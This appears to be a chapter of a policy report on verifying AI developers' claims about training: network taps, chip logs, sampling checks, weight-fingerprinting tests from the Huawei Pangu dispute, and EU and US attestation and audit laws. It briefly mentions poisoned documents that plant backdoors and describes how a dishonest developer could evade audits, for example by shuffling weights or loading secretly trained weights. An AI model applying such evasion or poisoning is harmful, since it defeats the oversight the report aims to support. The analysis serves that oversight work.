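Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe two possible witnesses for the network. One is a tap that the auditor owns and installs on the cables. The other is a network card with its own processor, which runs approved software and signs a report about that software, as an enclave does. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, had earlier proposed using the AI chip itself as the witness.

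| Witness | What it records | Whom the auditor has to trust | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Digests of traffic between machines | Whoever builds, installs and guards the tap | Calculations inside one machine, and machines without taps |
| Attested network card | The same traffic | The card's manufacturer and its software | The same, plus traffic that tampered software misreports |
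| Chip log | Occasional digests of the weights in the chip's memory | The chipmaker, the tracking of chips and physical inspections | Small runs, and chips that keep no logs |

A tap gives the best protection against a well-funded developer because it doesn't depend on the developer's equipment. But nobody has yet developed an open design that can hash traffic at 400 gigabits per second. The auditor also needs a reliable way to match the bytes on a cable to the numbers in the model. NVIDIA's NCCL, the usual communication software, lays out its messages differently depending on its settings, and some messages contain partial sums. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also leave open what happens if somebody compromises the tap or its operator colludes with Osier.

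Network cards would be easier to introduce because data centres can add them to existing clusters. Speed is still a problem, since NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card can hash about 10 gigabytes per second, while a 400-gigabit link carries 50. A dishonest developer might also tamper with the card's software or obtain altered cards through the supply chain. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore see the cards as a temporary solution and want taps in the long run.

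Shavit's proposal is designed to detect training runs that the developer has not declared. At random moments, each chip's built-in software pauses the work, copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and records a digest of it. The timing has to be random because otherwise Osier could load harmless weights just before each snapshot. Later, an inspector selects some of Osier's chips, reads their logs and examines the hardware for tampering. Osier has to supply a training transcript that accounts for each recorded snapshot.

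Shavit considers an average of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day. Over 40 days, a chip would have a chance of $1-e^{-4}$, or 98%, of recording at least one. If a share $q$ of Osier's chips took part in the secret run, a simplified form of Shavit's formula gives the number of chips $s$ that the inspector needs to examine:

$$s \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log\big(1-q(1-e^{-fT})\big)},$$

where $p$ is the desired probability of finding a snapshot, $f$ the number of snapshots per day and $T$ the length of the run in days. If Osier used 512 of its 5,120 chips, then $q$ is 0.1, and examining 23 chips gives a 90% chance of finding evidence.

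A worldwide system would require far more work. Shavit estimates that detecting any run of about $10^{25}$ operations among ten million chips would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, compared with 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

A snapshot contains weights but not the data that produced them, so after finding it, the inspector still needs a way to tell a true transcript from a forged one. Shavit leaves this problem open, and Proof-of-Training-Data, which Shavit helped develop, is an attempt to solve it.

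Chip logs also depend on knowing where the chips are. Shavit proposes tracking them from the factory to each owner, since only a few factories can make them. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Chips also cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

A thorough inspection system would need both taps and chip logs as witnesses. Taps can show that the declared run happened on the declared cluster, but Osier might own another cluster that has no taps. Chip logs could reveal that second cluster, but they record too little to confirm every step of the declared run.

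### How many steps the auditor has to check

If a share $f$ of the steps is false and the auditor checks $k$ steps at random, the chance of finding at least one false step is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^k.$$

This assumes that the auditor always recognises a false step when checking it. For a run of one million steps:

| False steps | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
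| 10,000 (1%) | 95% | 300 |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 26% | 3,000 |
| 10 (0.001%) | 0.3% | 260,000 |
| 1 (0.0001%) | 0.03% | 950,000 |

The 400,000 pirated books are therefore easy to detect if Osier trained on them in the observed run and left them out of the committed dataset. They contain more than twice as much text as the declared data, so about two-thirds of the training steps would use undeclared text if Osier never mixed the two in the same step. Checking five random steps would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that used undeclared text.

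A few books of 125,000 tokens each, however, would fit into a single step of a large run, since a batch of 1,024 texts with 2,048 tokens each contains about two million tokens. Ten steps could also hold many copies of the 500 mathematics questions and their answers, which might improve Osier's score, or poisoned documents that plant a backdoor. With 300 checks, the auditor would miss each of these additions more than 99% of the time.

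More checks would quickly become expensive. The proposal estimates that checking a complete step costs $14,000, so 300 checks would cost $4.2 million and 260,000 would cost $3.6 billion. Checking one operation costs only about $12, but it covers a tiny part of a step, and Osier could confine the false numbers to another part.

A single false step can also hide a great deal of training. Osier could use a secret cluster to train on all the books, then load the resulting weights at one step of the observed run. Every later step would be correct. A verifier with access to the weights could detect the sudden jump with checks like Proof-of-Learning's, but here the auditor sees only digests. Unless a tap happens to record the transfer, the auditor can catch this only by selecting that exact step to check or by finding the secret cluster.

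Hardware faults make the evidence less clear, because chips occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect about 100 to 1,000 such faults in a run of ten million GPU-hours. If an auditor found one of ten false steps, Osier could blame a faulty chip. Distinguishing a fault from a falsified step would require statistical tests that do not yet exist.

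The auditor can also select only steps that Osier can reproduce. The 81 terabytes hold only 100 steps, and storing all 100,000 steps of the model in the cost estimate would take 81,000 terabytes. Osier could save occasional checkpoints and repeat the training from there, or the auditor could check each period of training before Osier deletes the weights from that period. The rules must treat a missing answer as a failure, because otherwise Osier could hide a step by claiming to have lost its files.

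### Which of Osier's failures the proofs expose

The table compares a proof of every training step with random checks of a run that has network taps. It assumes that somebody has linked the final commitment in the proof to the digest of the released model.

| Failure | Proof of every step | Random checks with network taps |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider swaps a file after signing | Yes | Yes |
| Osier leaves out a dataset | Yes, unless Osier mixed it into a declared dataset | Yes for a large dataset used openly in the observed run, but probably not for a few books |
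| Osier tests one checkpoint and releases another | Only if the test result names the tested checkpoint's digest | Only if the test result names the tested checkpoint's digest |
| Osier leaves out a bad evaluation result | No | No |
| Osier leaves out an earlier training stage | Only if the proof also covers how Osier generated the starting weights | No, in the proposal's basic version |

The auditor could learn some of the hidden information by asking for further proofs about the data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier inside the proof on a random sample of the committed documents. A sample of about 15,000 would be enough to estimate the share of documents the classifier flags to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. A classifier could recognise books mixed into the web text, but a book's text does not show whether Osier bought a licence for it.

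The hidden starting model requires another rule. A commitment to the starting weights fixes them without showing where they came from, so Osier could commit to another developer's model and correctly prove every later training step. Shavit suggests requiring developers to generate the starting weights from a seed, as Proof-of-Training-Data does. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a similar addition but do not consider it ready for use.

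## Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen: testing a claimed origin against the weights

When a developer hides the model it started from, outsiders may have only the finished weights to examine, without a training record. An online group called HonestAGI was in this position in July 2025, when it accused Huawei of building its language model Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model by Alibaba. Huawei had released its model on 30 June, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. HonestAGI posted its paper on GitHub on 4 July, and Huawei denied the accusation the next day.

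### What HonestAGI measured

Each layer of a language model contains four attention matrices (query, key, value and output), which control how the model combines information from different words. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, the HonestAGI paper, calculated the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the numbers in each matrix, a measure of how widely they are spread. For each type of matrix, a model with $L$ layers has a list of $L$ such values. The similarity of models $A$ and $B$ is the correlation between their lists:

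$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}\big((\sigma_1^A,\dots,\sigma_L^A),\,(\sigma_1^B,\dots,\sigma_L^B)\big).$$

Suppose the query matrices of one four-layer model have spreads of 0.010, 0.012, 0.015 and 0.019, and those of another have spreads of 0.030, 0.033, 0.041 and 0.048. The two lists have a correlation of 0.995 even though the second model's values are almost three times as large, because correlation depends only on the pattern across layers, not on scale.

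For Pangu and Qwen 2.5 14B, Yoon and colleagues found correlations of 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the key matrices, 0.939 for the value matrices and 0.973 for the output matrices. The average was 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

Yoon and colleagues also looked at models with documented parents. The curves of Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed when NVIDIA fine-tuned it. The pattern also largely survived in Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba made by "upcycling" a smaller model. In upcycling, a developer copies parts of an ordinary model into the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model and continues training. Yoon and colleagues inferred that Huawei had upcycled Qwen 2.5 14B. They also accused Huawei of possible fabrication in its technical report, which describes training on 13 trillion tokens.

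### Huawei's answer and the objections to the method

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab described the model as the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips and claimed important innovations in its architecture.

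HonestAGI had also pointed to a copyright line in Huawei's published code that named the Qwen team and Alibaba, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the news site TMTPost. Huawei replied that it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. The copyright line fits that explanation, since it suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which is common practice, but it is weak evidence of where the weights came from.

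It was hard to put questions to the accusers. zhangxinyue described an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, and The Decoder reported that somebody had deleted the analysis from GitHub, though an archived copy remained. But anyone with the two models' weights can repeat the calculation without having to trust the accusers.

The meaning of the 0.927 correlation is less clear. Yoon and colleagues give no error rate for their method, and a list of spreads contains little information. In the four-layer example, the correlation is high simply because both lists rise with depth, which could happen in two unrelated models. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, so a similar training recipe might explain part of the resemblance.

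Later work strengthens this objection. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compares four ways to fingerprint weights, and one, PDF, gives high scores even to models of independent origin. PDF is probably HonestAGI's measure, which Yoon and colleagues call "Parameter Distribution Fingerprinting".

The resemblance between Pangu and Qwen appeared in all four types of attention matrix and in the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. HonestAGI therefore had good reason to ask for an investigation, but its measurement didn't prove that Pangu came from Qwen.

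The dispute still appears unsettled. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, complain that no neutral party could recompute the numbers. In June 2026 DIGITIMES still mentioned the damage to Pangu's reputation in the headline *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit* (2026). The following month Huawei released the weights, basic inference code and a technical report for a 505-billion-parameter successor, according to 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026). Outsiders can test those weights too, but that won't show how the 2025 model began.

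### Did two models start from the same weights?

A better test would show how often unrelated models look alike by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes one that requires both models' weights and checks whether the models started training from independently chosen random weights.

The test uses the thousands of hidden units in each layer. Their order is arbitrary, because a developer can shuffle them without changing the model's answers, as long as the connecting weights move too. There is therefore no reason to expect two independent models to have similar units in the same positions. Fine-tuning changes a model's units but keeps them in the same order.

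1. The tester pairs each unit in model A with a similar unit in model B, using every unit once.
2. If unit $i$ in A has its partner at position $\pi(i)$ in B, and the layer has $h$ units, the tester calculates the rank correlation

$$r = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}.$$

3. The tester converts $r$ into a p-value, the probability of at least this much agreement between independent models.
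4. The tester repeats this for every layer and combines the p-values.

With five units, a fine-tuned copy would typically give the partners 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so $r = 1$. Two independent models might give 3, 5, 1, 4, 2. The squared differences add up to 26, so $r = 1 - 156/120 = -0.3$. Five units could all match in order by chance, but this would almost never happen with thousands.

The test's false-alarm rate follows from the mathematics. If the tester accuses only when the p-value is below 0.001, one in a thousand pairs of independently trained models will produce a false alarm, whatever data they were trained on. This assumes that training treated all hidden units alike, as ordinary methods do. Only one of the two models has to meet this condition, so Alibaba could rely on the false-alarm rate without believing anything Huawei said about Pangu's training.

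Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama-7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, it detected all 69 that were related, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of further training after Llama 2. Huawei reported 13 trillion tokens for Pangu, about 17 times as many, so the result doesn't guarantee that the test would still detect a link to Qwen.

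Similar training doesn't seem to cause false alarms. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same dataset, but with different starting weights and document orders, and compared them at four checkpoints between 100 million and 18 billion tokens. Their four tests produced 16 p-values, and only one was below 0.05 (0.027), about what chance would produce.

A dishonest developer can defeat the basic test by shuffling the units after training. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that uses two matrices that feed the same hidden units in most current models. Any shuffle that preserves the model's answers should reorder both matrices in the same way, so the tester matches the two models' units once using each matrix and checks whether the two matchings agree. This test has no exact error rate, but its results on the 141 independent pairs were distributed as true p-values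 would be. It still detected a related model when the researchers retrained any one of its 32 feed-forward layers from scratch.

The second test also works on models with different architectures. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had probably used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. In principle, a reviewer could compare each of Pangu's sub-networks with the Qwen layer it allegedly came from.

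Neither test can show which of two related models was derived from the other, or whether both were derived from a third. Both tests also classify a distilled model, one trained on another model's answers, as independent if it started from its own random weights.

### Testing through an API

If the suspect model is available only through an API, a tester can still compare its answers with those of a possible parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send both models the same random prompts and record how often the two models choose the same next token. They test whether the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the unrelated control models.

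Suppose a suspect model agrees with the possible parent on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts, and with the closest control model on 1,350. The probability of a difference at least this large (five percentage points) arising by chance is about 0.00005. With only 100 prompts, the probability for the same five-point difference would be about 0.24, too high to show that the models are related. The procedure also uses a stricter threshold when there are many control models, because each comparison adds another chance of a false result.

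Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face in two collections. In the table, precision is the share of the tester's claims of derivation that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models that the tester identified.

| Prompts | Precision, models of 1–4 billion parameters | Recall, same models | Precision, models under 1 billion | Recall, same models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
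| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Sending more prompts finds more derived models but also causes more false accusations, because the tester begins to detect similarities unrelated to descent. Nikolić and colleagues report 90–95% precision and 80–90% recall with 3,000 prompts. That is useful for deciding which models to investigate, but one accusation in every ten to twenty would be wrong, which is too many to justify publishing an accusation on this evidence alone.

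The choice of control models strongly affects precision. With only four, chosen at random, precision fell to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, which contained many specialised models. Two medical models, for example, may resemble each other simply because both learned the same subject. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the developer isn't trying to evade the test, and their largest models have 4 billion parameters, compared with Pangu's 72 billion.

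### Newer results from 2026

Bin Adil and Aamir combine HonestAGI's measure with three other comparisons of weights. Their tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion parameters, instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes. In their benchmark, it found the correct parent of all 13 derived models and wrongly flagged none of the 107 unrelated pairs. With so few pairs, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%. The benchmark also takes its correct answers from developers' own documents, so it couldn't settle a case like Pangu, where people dispute the developer's account.

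The tool leaves unclear cases undecided because Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than missing a parent model. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which its developer made by enlarging a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Bin Adil and Aamir also warn that some published attacks defeat fingerprints that researchers had thought robust.

Tests based on a model's answers still have trouble identifying its exact parent. *TokenPrint* (2026) examined five models that were built from known Qwen or Llama models and then trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1. For each, it ranked 33 candidates by similarity. The true parent came first in one case and second in the other four, behind a close relative from the same developer.

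### What signed records would have changed

If Huawei had signed a statement on 30 June saying that it trained Pangu independently, the signature would have shown only that Huawei made the claim, and Huawei made it under its own name on 5 July anyway. A signature on the released files would have identified them as Huawei's, but the dispute was about where the weights had come from.

If Huawei had put digests of intermediate checkpoints in a public log during training, they would have been much more useful. One digest per 100 billion tokens would make 130 for the whole run, or about 4 kilobytes. Storing the checkpoints themselves would cost more. At OPEN-1B's ratio of storage to parameters, each checkpoint would take up about 720 gigabytes, and all 130 about 94 terabytes. That is still a small expense for a company that trains models of this size.

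A reviewer accepted by both sides could then have proceeded as follows:

1. Hash the checkpoints that Huawei hands over and compare them with the logged digests.
2. Test the earliest checkpoint against Qwen 2.5 14B. If Huawei began with Qwen's weights, the resemblance should be strongest here, before trillions of tokens of further training.
3. Test neighbouring checkpoints against each other. If Huawei switched to other weights halfway through, the checkpoints on either side of the switch would look independent.
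4. Repeat a few short stretches of training, as in Proof-of-Learning.
5. Compare the last checkpoint with the released model.

The log's timestamps could have shown that Huawei did not start from the published Qwen weights, if Huawei had logged an early Pangu checkpoint before Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 and the later checkpoints clearly continued from it. If Pangu's training began later, the timestamps alone would not have ruled out copying, but they would still have shown that Huawei hadn't invented the checkpoints after the accusation.

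These records could have cleared Huawei fairly quickly if its denial was true, whereas its statement of 5 July gave outsiders nothing to check. To support a false denial, Huawei would have had to forge a series of checkpoints during training, before it knew what a reviewer would ask for. Proof-of-Learning's history suggests that a determined developer might manage this, so the reviewer would need more than one kind of test.

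Without signed provenance records, a statistical test can contradict a claim about a model's origin but can't confirm it. Osier states that it trained Osier-1 from random initial weights. If Osier-1's hidden units match those of another developer's earlier model, that statement is almost certainly false, and anyone with both sets of weights can discover this without Osier's help.

If the units don't line up, Osier's statement could still be false. The tester may have picked the wrong candidate, or the real parent may be an unpublished model. Osier may also have disguised the weights or trained them for so long that they no longer resemble the parent's.

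Even a clear match between two models' weights provides only a small part of a provenance record. It doesn't show which model came first, so if two developers released related models in the same week, a reviewer would need dated evidence to tell who had copied whom. It also doesn't show what the copier did next, such as whether it trained the model on pirated books.

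## Laws that rely on the developer's own statement

When HonestAGI accused Huawei of building Pangu from another company's model, Huawei answered with a press statement. A developer that has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now has to answer the same question in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. In the "model dependencies" field, the developer names any earlier general-purpose model that it modified or fine-tuned, or writes "N/A". If Osier writes "N/A" for Osier-1, that is as false as the "none (random numbers)" in its handmade record, but a regulator can fine Osier for the false answer on the form.

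### Osier fills in the European form

A general-purpose model, in the EU's AI Act, is roughly one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, lists four duties for the developer of such a model:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, which the Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request;
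- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content.

Signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is voluntary. Until the EU has a formal standard, developers can use the code to show that they comply, and those that don't sign must satisfy the Commission by other means. The form is part of the code's transparency chapter (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), which also commits signatories to protecting their documentation against unintended alteration. A digital signature would do this well.

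Some of Osier's answers might look like this. The last column shows whether Osier also has to give the answer to companies that build on its model. If it doesn't, only the authorities can get the answer, and only on request.

| Field | Osier's answer | Do customers receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model authenticity | Root digest 58ea...b2f4 | No |
| Model dependencies | N/A | Yes |
| Training process | Random starting weights, then one pass through the data | No |
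| Data provenance | Web crawling; publicly available datasets | Yes |
| Amount of training data | $1.7 \times 10^7$ documents | No |

The authenticity field is for evidence of where the model comes from, and the form gives a secure hash as an example. With a hash filled in, the form has both parts of an attestation, a subject and a set of claims about it, and lacks only the signature. But Osier could leave the field blank, because the developer has to provide this evidence only "where available". For a model that runs as an online service, the form's example is a web address, which stays the same when Osier changes the weights behind it.

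The exemption for open-source models makes the field even less useful. A developer that releases its weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the architecture and use, doesn't have to keep this documentation unless the Act classifies the model as having systemic risk. The exemption therefore removes many models whose files anyone could hash and leaves many whose files no outsider can see.

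A developer can omit much of its training data without changing the figure it reports in the field for the amount of data. Osier declares 17 million documents, but the 400,000 pirated books it leaves out bring the real total to 17.4 million. The AI Office receives the figure to two significant digits, so both totals come out as $1.7 \times 10^7$. The form lets the developer choose the unit, and Osier chose documents. If it had to count tokens, the books would more than triple the total.

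A count in tokens would also let the AI Office compare answers with one another. The form has fields for the number of parameters $N$ and the computation $C$ used in training. For an ordinary dense model that processes $T$ tokens, counting repeats, these are related by

$$C \approx 6NT.$$

If Osier declares its real computation but only a third of its tokens, $C$ will be about three times too large. Osier could explain this by claiming three passes through the data, but it described one pass in its answer about the training process, so it would have to change that answer too. It could instead understate the computation, but network taps might expose that. The form therefore makes lying a little harder, as long as someone calculates $C$.

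The copy of the form has no field for test scores, although Article 53 includes evaluation results in the technical documentation. Developers of models with systemic risk have additional duties to assess and reduce risks. A smaller developer could truthfully fill in every field without mentioning a bad malware result.

The public summary is the only one of these documents that a publisher outside the industry would normally see. Open-source developers have to publish one too. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must use the official template. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) defines the form's categories of data: web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from other companies, user data, synthetic data and data collected by other means. If Osier downloaded the books from a pirate website,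 "web crawling" would be a truthful answer. A publisher can learn from the summary what kind of source Osier used, but not whether its own books were in the data.

### What the Commission can do about a false answer

Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, the Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. It can request the documentation and any further information it needs. If that isn't enough to assess compliance, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations, it can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

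The Commission can fine a developer for answering a request with incorrect, misleading or incomplete information. It could therefore fine Osier for leaving out the books, even if Osier never claimed that its answer was complete.

Osier keeps the form until the AI Office requests it. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only the items that are strictly necessary. The authorities must keep the answers confidential, which protects trade secrets but means that the people most likely to recognise a false answer, such as the developer whose weights Osier took, see very little of the form. In the terms of Trillian's Claimant Model, the EU has appointed an arbiter but excluded most of the possible claim verifiers.

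### The US form for software suppliers

The United States tried having suppliers of ordinary software sign a form about their own development practices, then largely gave it up. President Biden issued an executive order in May 2021 in response to the SolarWinds breach, in which alleged Russian hackers got into federal agencies. In September 2022 the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to use software only from suppliers that attested to secure development practices.

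CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) contains the final version, which the US cybersecurity agency published in March 2024. The signer attests, "to the best of my knowledge", that the supplier consistently does four things:

1. It develops and builds its software in secure environments, for instance by separating them from one another and requiring multi-factor login.
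2. It makes a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy.
3. It maintains provenance records for its own code and outside components "to the greatest extent feasible".
4. It checks for security flaws, and has a process for fixing them and for accepting reports from outsiders.

The chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company has to sign CISA's self-attestation form. Earlier drafts required the chief executive or chief operating officer to sign, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*. Anyone who wilfully gives false information on the form may violate a federal law on false statements, which carries up to five years in prison. If the supplier attaches a report from an approved outside assessor, nobody at the company has to sign.

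CISA's form identifies software by name, version number and release date, but not by a digest, which would have tied each attestation to one exact version. A supplier could also make one attestation for the whole company, and attestations covered later versions of a named product until the supplier told the agencies that its practices had changed. Leaving out the digest was sensible for a statement about how a company works, because its practices should stay the same after an update, but it would be a poor choice for a statement about the data in one checkpoint.

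(The form also left out software that anyone can obtain free of charge. An agency that downloaded Osier-1 for nothing would not have needed an attestation, whereas one that paid for Osier's API probably would have, because the rules covered online services that change continuously.)

Biden's government concluded that the signatures were not enough. An order of 16 January 2025, in the Federal Register's *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), complained that some suppliers promised good practices yet left well-known vulnerabilities unfixed. It set out a plan for checking what they had signed:

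1. New contract terms would require suppliers to send CISA machine-readable attestations, supporting records (which the order calls artifacts) and a list of their customers among federal agencies.
2. CISA would check that every attestation was complete, and would continuously validate a sample of them against the supporting records.
3. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results, naming the supplier and the software version.
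4. The Director could refer attestations that failed to the Attorney General.

The plan left CISA to study new ways of producing and verifying machine-readable attestations and to choose a common format, so records like those of in-toto and SLSA might have been used. It did not require cryptographic signatures. Checking a sample also gives every supplier some reason to worry, just as an auditor's random choice of training steps does.

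President Trump deleted the whole plan on 6 June 2025, 141 days after the first order, in an order published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). The first order had allowed up to 30 days to draft the contract terms and another 120 to change the purchasing rules, so the deadline for the new rules had not yet arrived. OMB ended the requirement for the form itself on 23 January 2026.

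### Was the form a burden?

OMB's director, Vought (2026), gave the reasons in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. He called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also objected that it had kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware. Paul, Weiss' *Trump's New Cyber Executive Order Preserves Many Cyber Initiatives* records that the administration had used almost the same words about the checks it dropped in June 2025.

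Agencies may still use the form. They may also write contracts that require a supplier to provide a software bill of materials on request. For a cloud platform, Vought tells agencies to ask for a list of what runs in production, which is useful for anyone who buys a model as an online service.

Nick Leiserson, who worked on cyber policy in Biden's White House, disputed that the forms were burdensome in CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo*. The government estimated that each form took three hours and 20 minutes to complete. He also expected separate forms from each agency to create more paperwork than a single shared form, and said the government was giving up a way to influence the software market through its purchases.

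Some of the industry agreed with him. Lipner, the executive director of SAFECode, an industry group that promotes secure software, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the form was not especially burdensome, since a company with a mature security programme would already meet the requirements and one attestation was valid for the whole federal government. SAFECode did complain that the form covered only some of the practices in the underlying government guidance.

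The critics seem to be right about the paperwork, although the three hours do not include the cost of adopting the practices, which could be large for a company that followed none of them before. Vought is right that the form was unproven, because nobody had systematically checked whether the suppliers who signed it were telling the truth. CISA's sample checks would have provided evidence of this, but the same administration had cancelled them seven months earlier.

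### Illinois brings in an auditor

Illinois requires large AI developers to have outside audits rather than relying on their word alone. The Illinois General Assembly passed Senate Bill 315 on 29 May 2026, and the bill has become law as *Public Act 104-0538*. The act covers developers that train frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used in training. The audit requirement applies to those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the act is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers.

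These companies first make several declarations of their own. They publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and update it every year. According to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315*, they also publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists the report's contents as the release date, languages, types of input and output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer also has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say how far outside evaluators took part.

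These items don't include a digest. The report concerns a named model, and Osier has to write a new report only if it modifies the model substantially. Osier has to judge whether its extra week of training after the mathematics test was a substantial change. If Osier decides it wasn't, a report about the earlier checkpoint stays in force for the later one.

According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The rest of the law takes effect a year earlier, so during 2027 the public has only the developers' own statements. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework.

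Latham & Watkins explain that the auditor may see unredacted material. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. According to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft, the auditor also cannot have a financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted version of the report, and the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the report. Even with these rules, an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has some reason to be lenient.

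The audit's main advantage over the signed records concerns the malware result that Osier withheld. If Osier's framework counts malware as a catastrophic risk, the auditor can compare the published summary with Osier's internal test results. The auditor still depends on Osier to hand over the right files, so a public log of planned tests would be very helpful. The pirated books probably fall outside the audit, since copyright infringement is not a catastrophic risk.

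Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a wider change from laws that make companies document how they manage risk to laws that make them demonstrate that their processes work. But an audit of a company's process can miss a false record for a particular checkpoint. An auditor could correctly find that Osier has a good procedure for recording its training data and generally follows it, but miss that staff bypassed it for one dataset.

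While the bill was in committee, state senator John Curran said he saw nothing to prevent his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The legislature then added rules on who may audit and what an audit must include. TechNet, a technology lobby group, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". That criticism is fair where a developer's framework contains promises such as "appropriate testing", but weaker where the developer has promised something specific, such as running a certain test on every released checkpoint.

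The penalties are small: up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to Carahsoft. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, so a customer who relied on a false report cannot sue under it.

### California's registry of auditors

California has started with Curran's question of who may call themselves an auditor. Governor Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, according to CIO Dive. Senate Bill 813 covers how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity.

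According to CalMatters' *AB 1405*, the bill as it stood in June 2026 would give the state until 1 January 2029 to open the auditor registry. By then, Illinois will have had a year of audits. The bill sets conflict-of-interest rules and would let the state remove an auditor from the registry or refer a case to the Attorney General. An auditor who knowingly let a developer's false statement pass would therefore also be at risk.

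An earlier version gave more detail about the audit report. The California Legislature's 2025 *AB 1405* analysis describes a report that gives the scope, the results and the documents behind them, and a statement by each auditor, "signed and dated", that the audit was completed. That version also banned knowing misrepresentations and required auditors to keep their documents for at least ten years. An auditor could not have a financial interest in the audited company apart from payment for the work, so the developer would pay for the audit here too.

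The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes minimum standards for audits carried out under other state laws. That version of the bill did not itself require a developer to hire an auditor. An auditor's statement, like an outside evaluator's test results, would be more useful if it included a digest of the model.

### What a signature adds to a penalty

None of these laws appears to require a cryptographic signature, and the hash in the EU form seems to be the only cryptographic evidence any of them mentions. The laws rely instead on documents, penalties and, in Illinois, inspection. A signature could still make the penalties easier to impose.

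Suppose the Commission requests Osier's documentation and later receives a tip about the pirated books. To fine Osier for a false answer it has to establish five things:

| What the Commission has to establish | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Osier gave the answer | A signature and certificate |
| Osier has not reworded it since | The signature, with a timestamp from a public log |
| The answer is about this model | A digest of the model's files |
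| The answer is false | The dataset, a rerun of the training, or testimony |
| Osier knew this or was careless | Internal messages and testimony |

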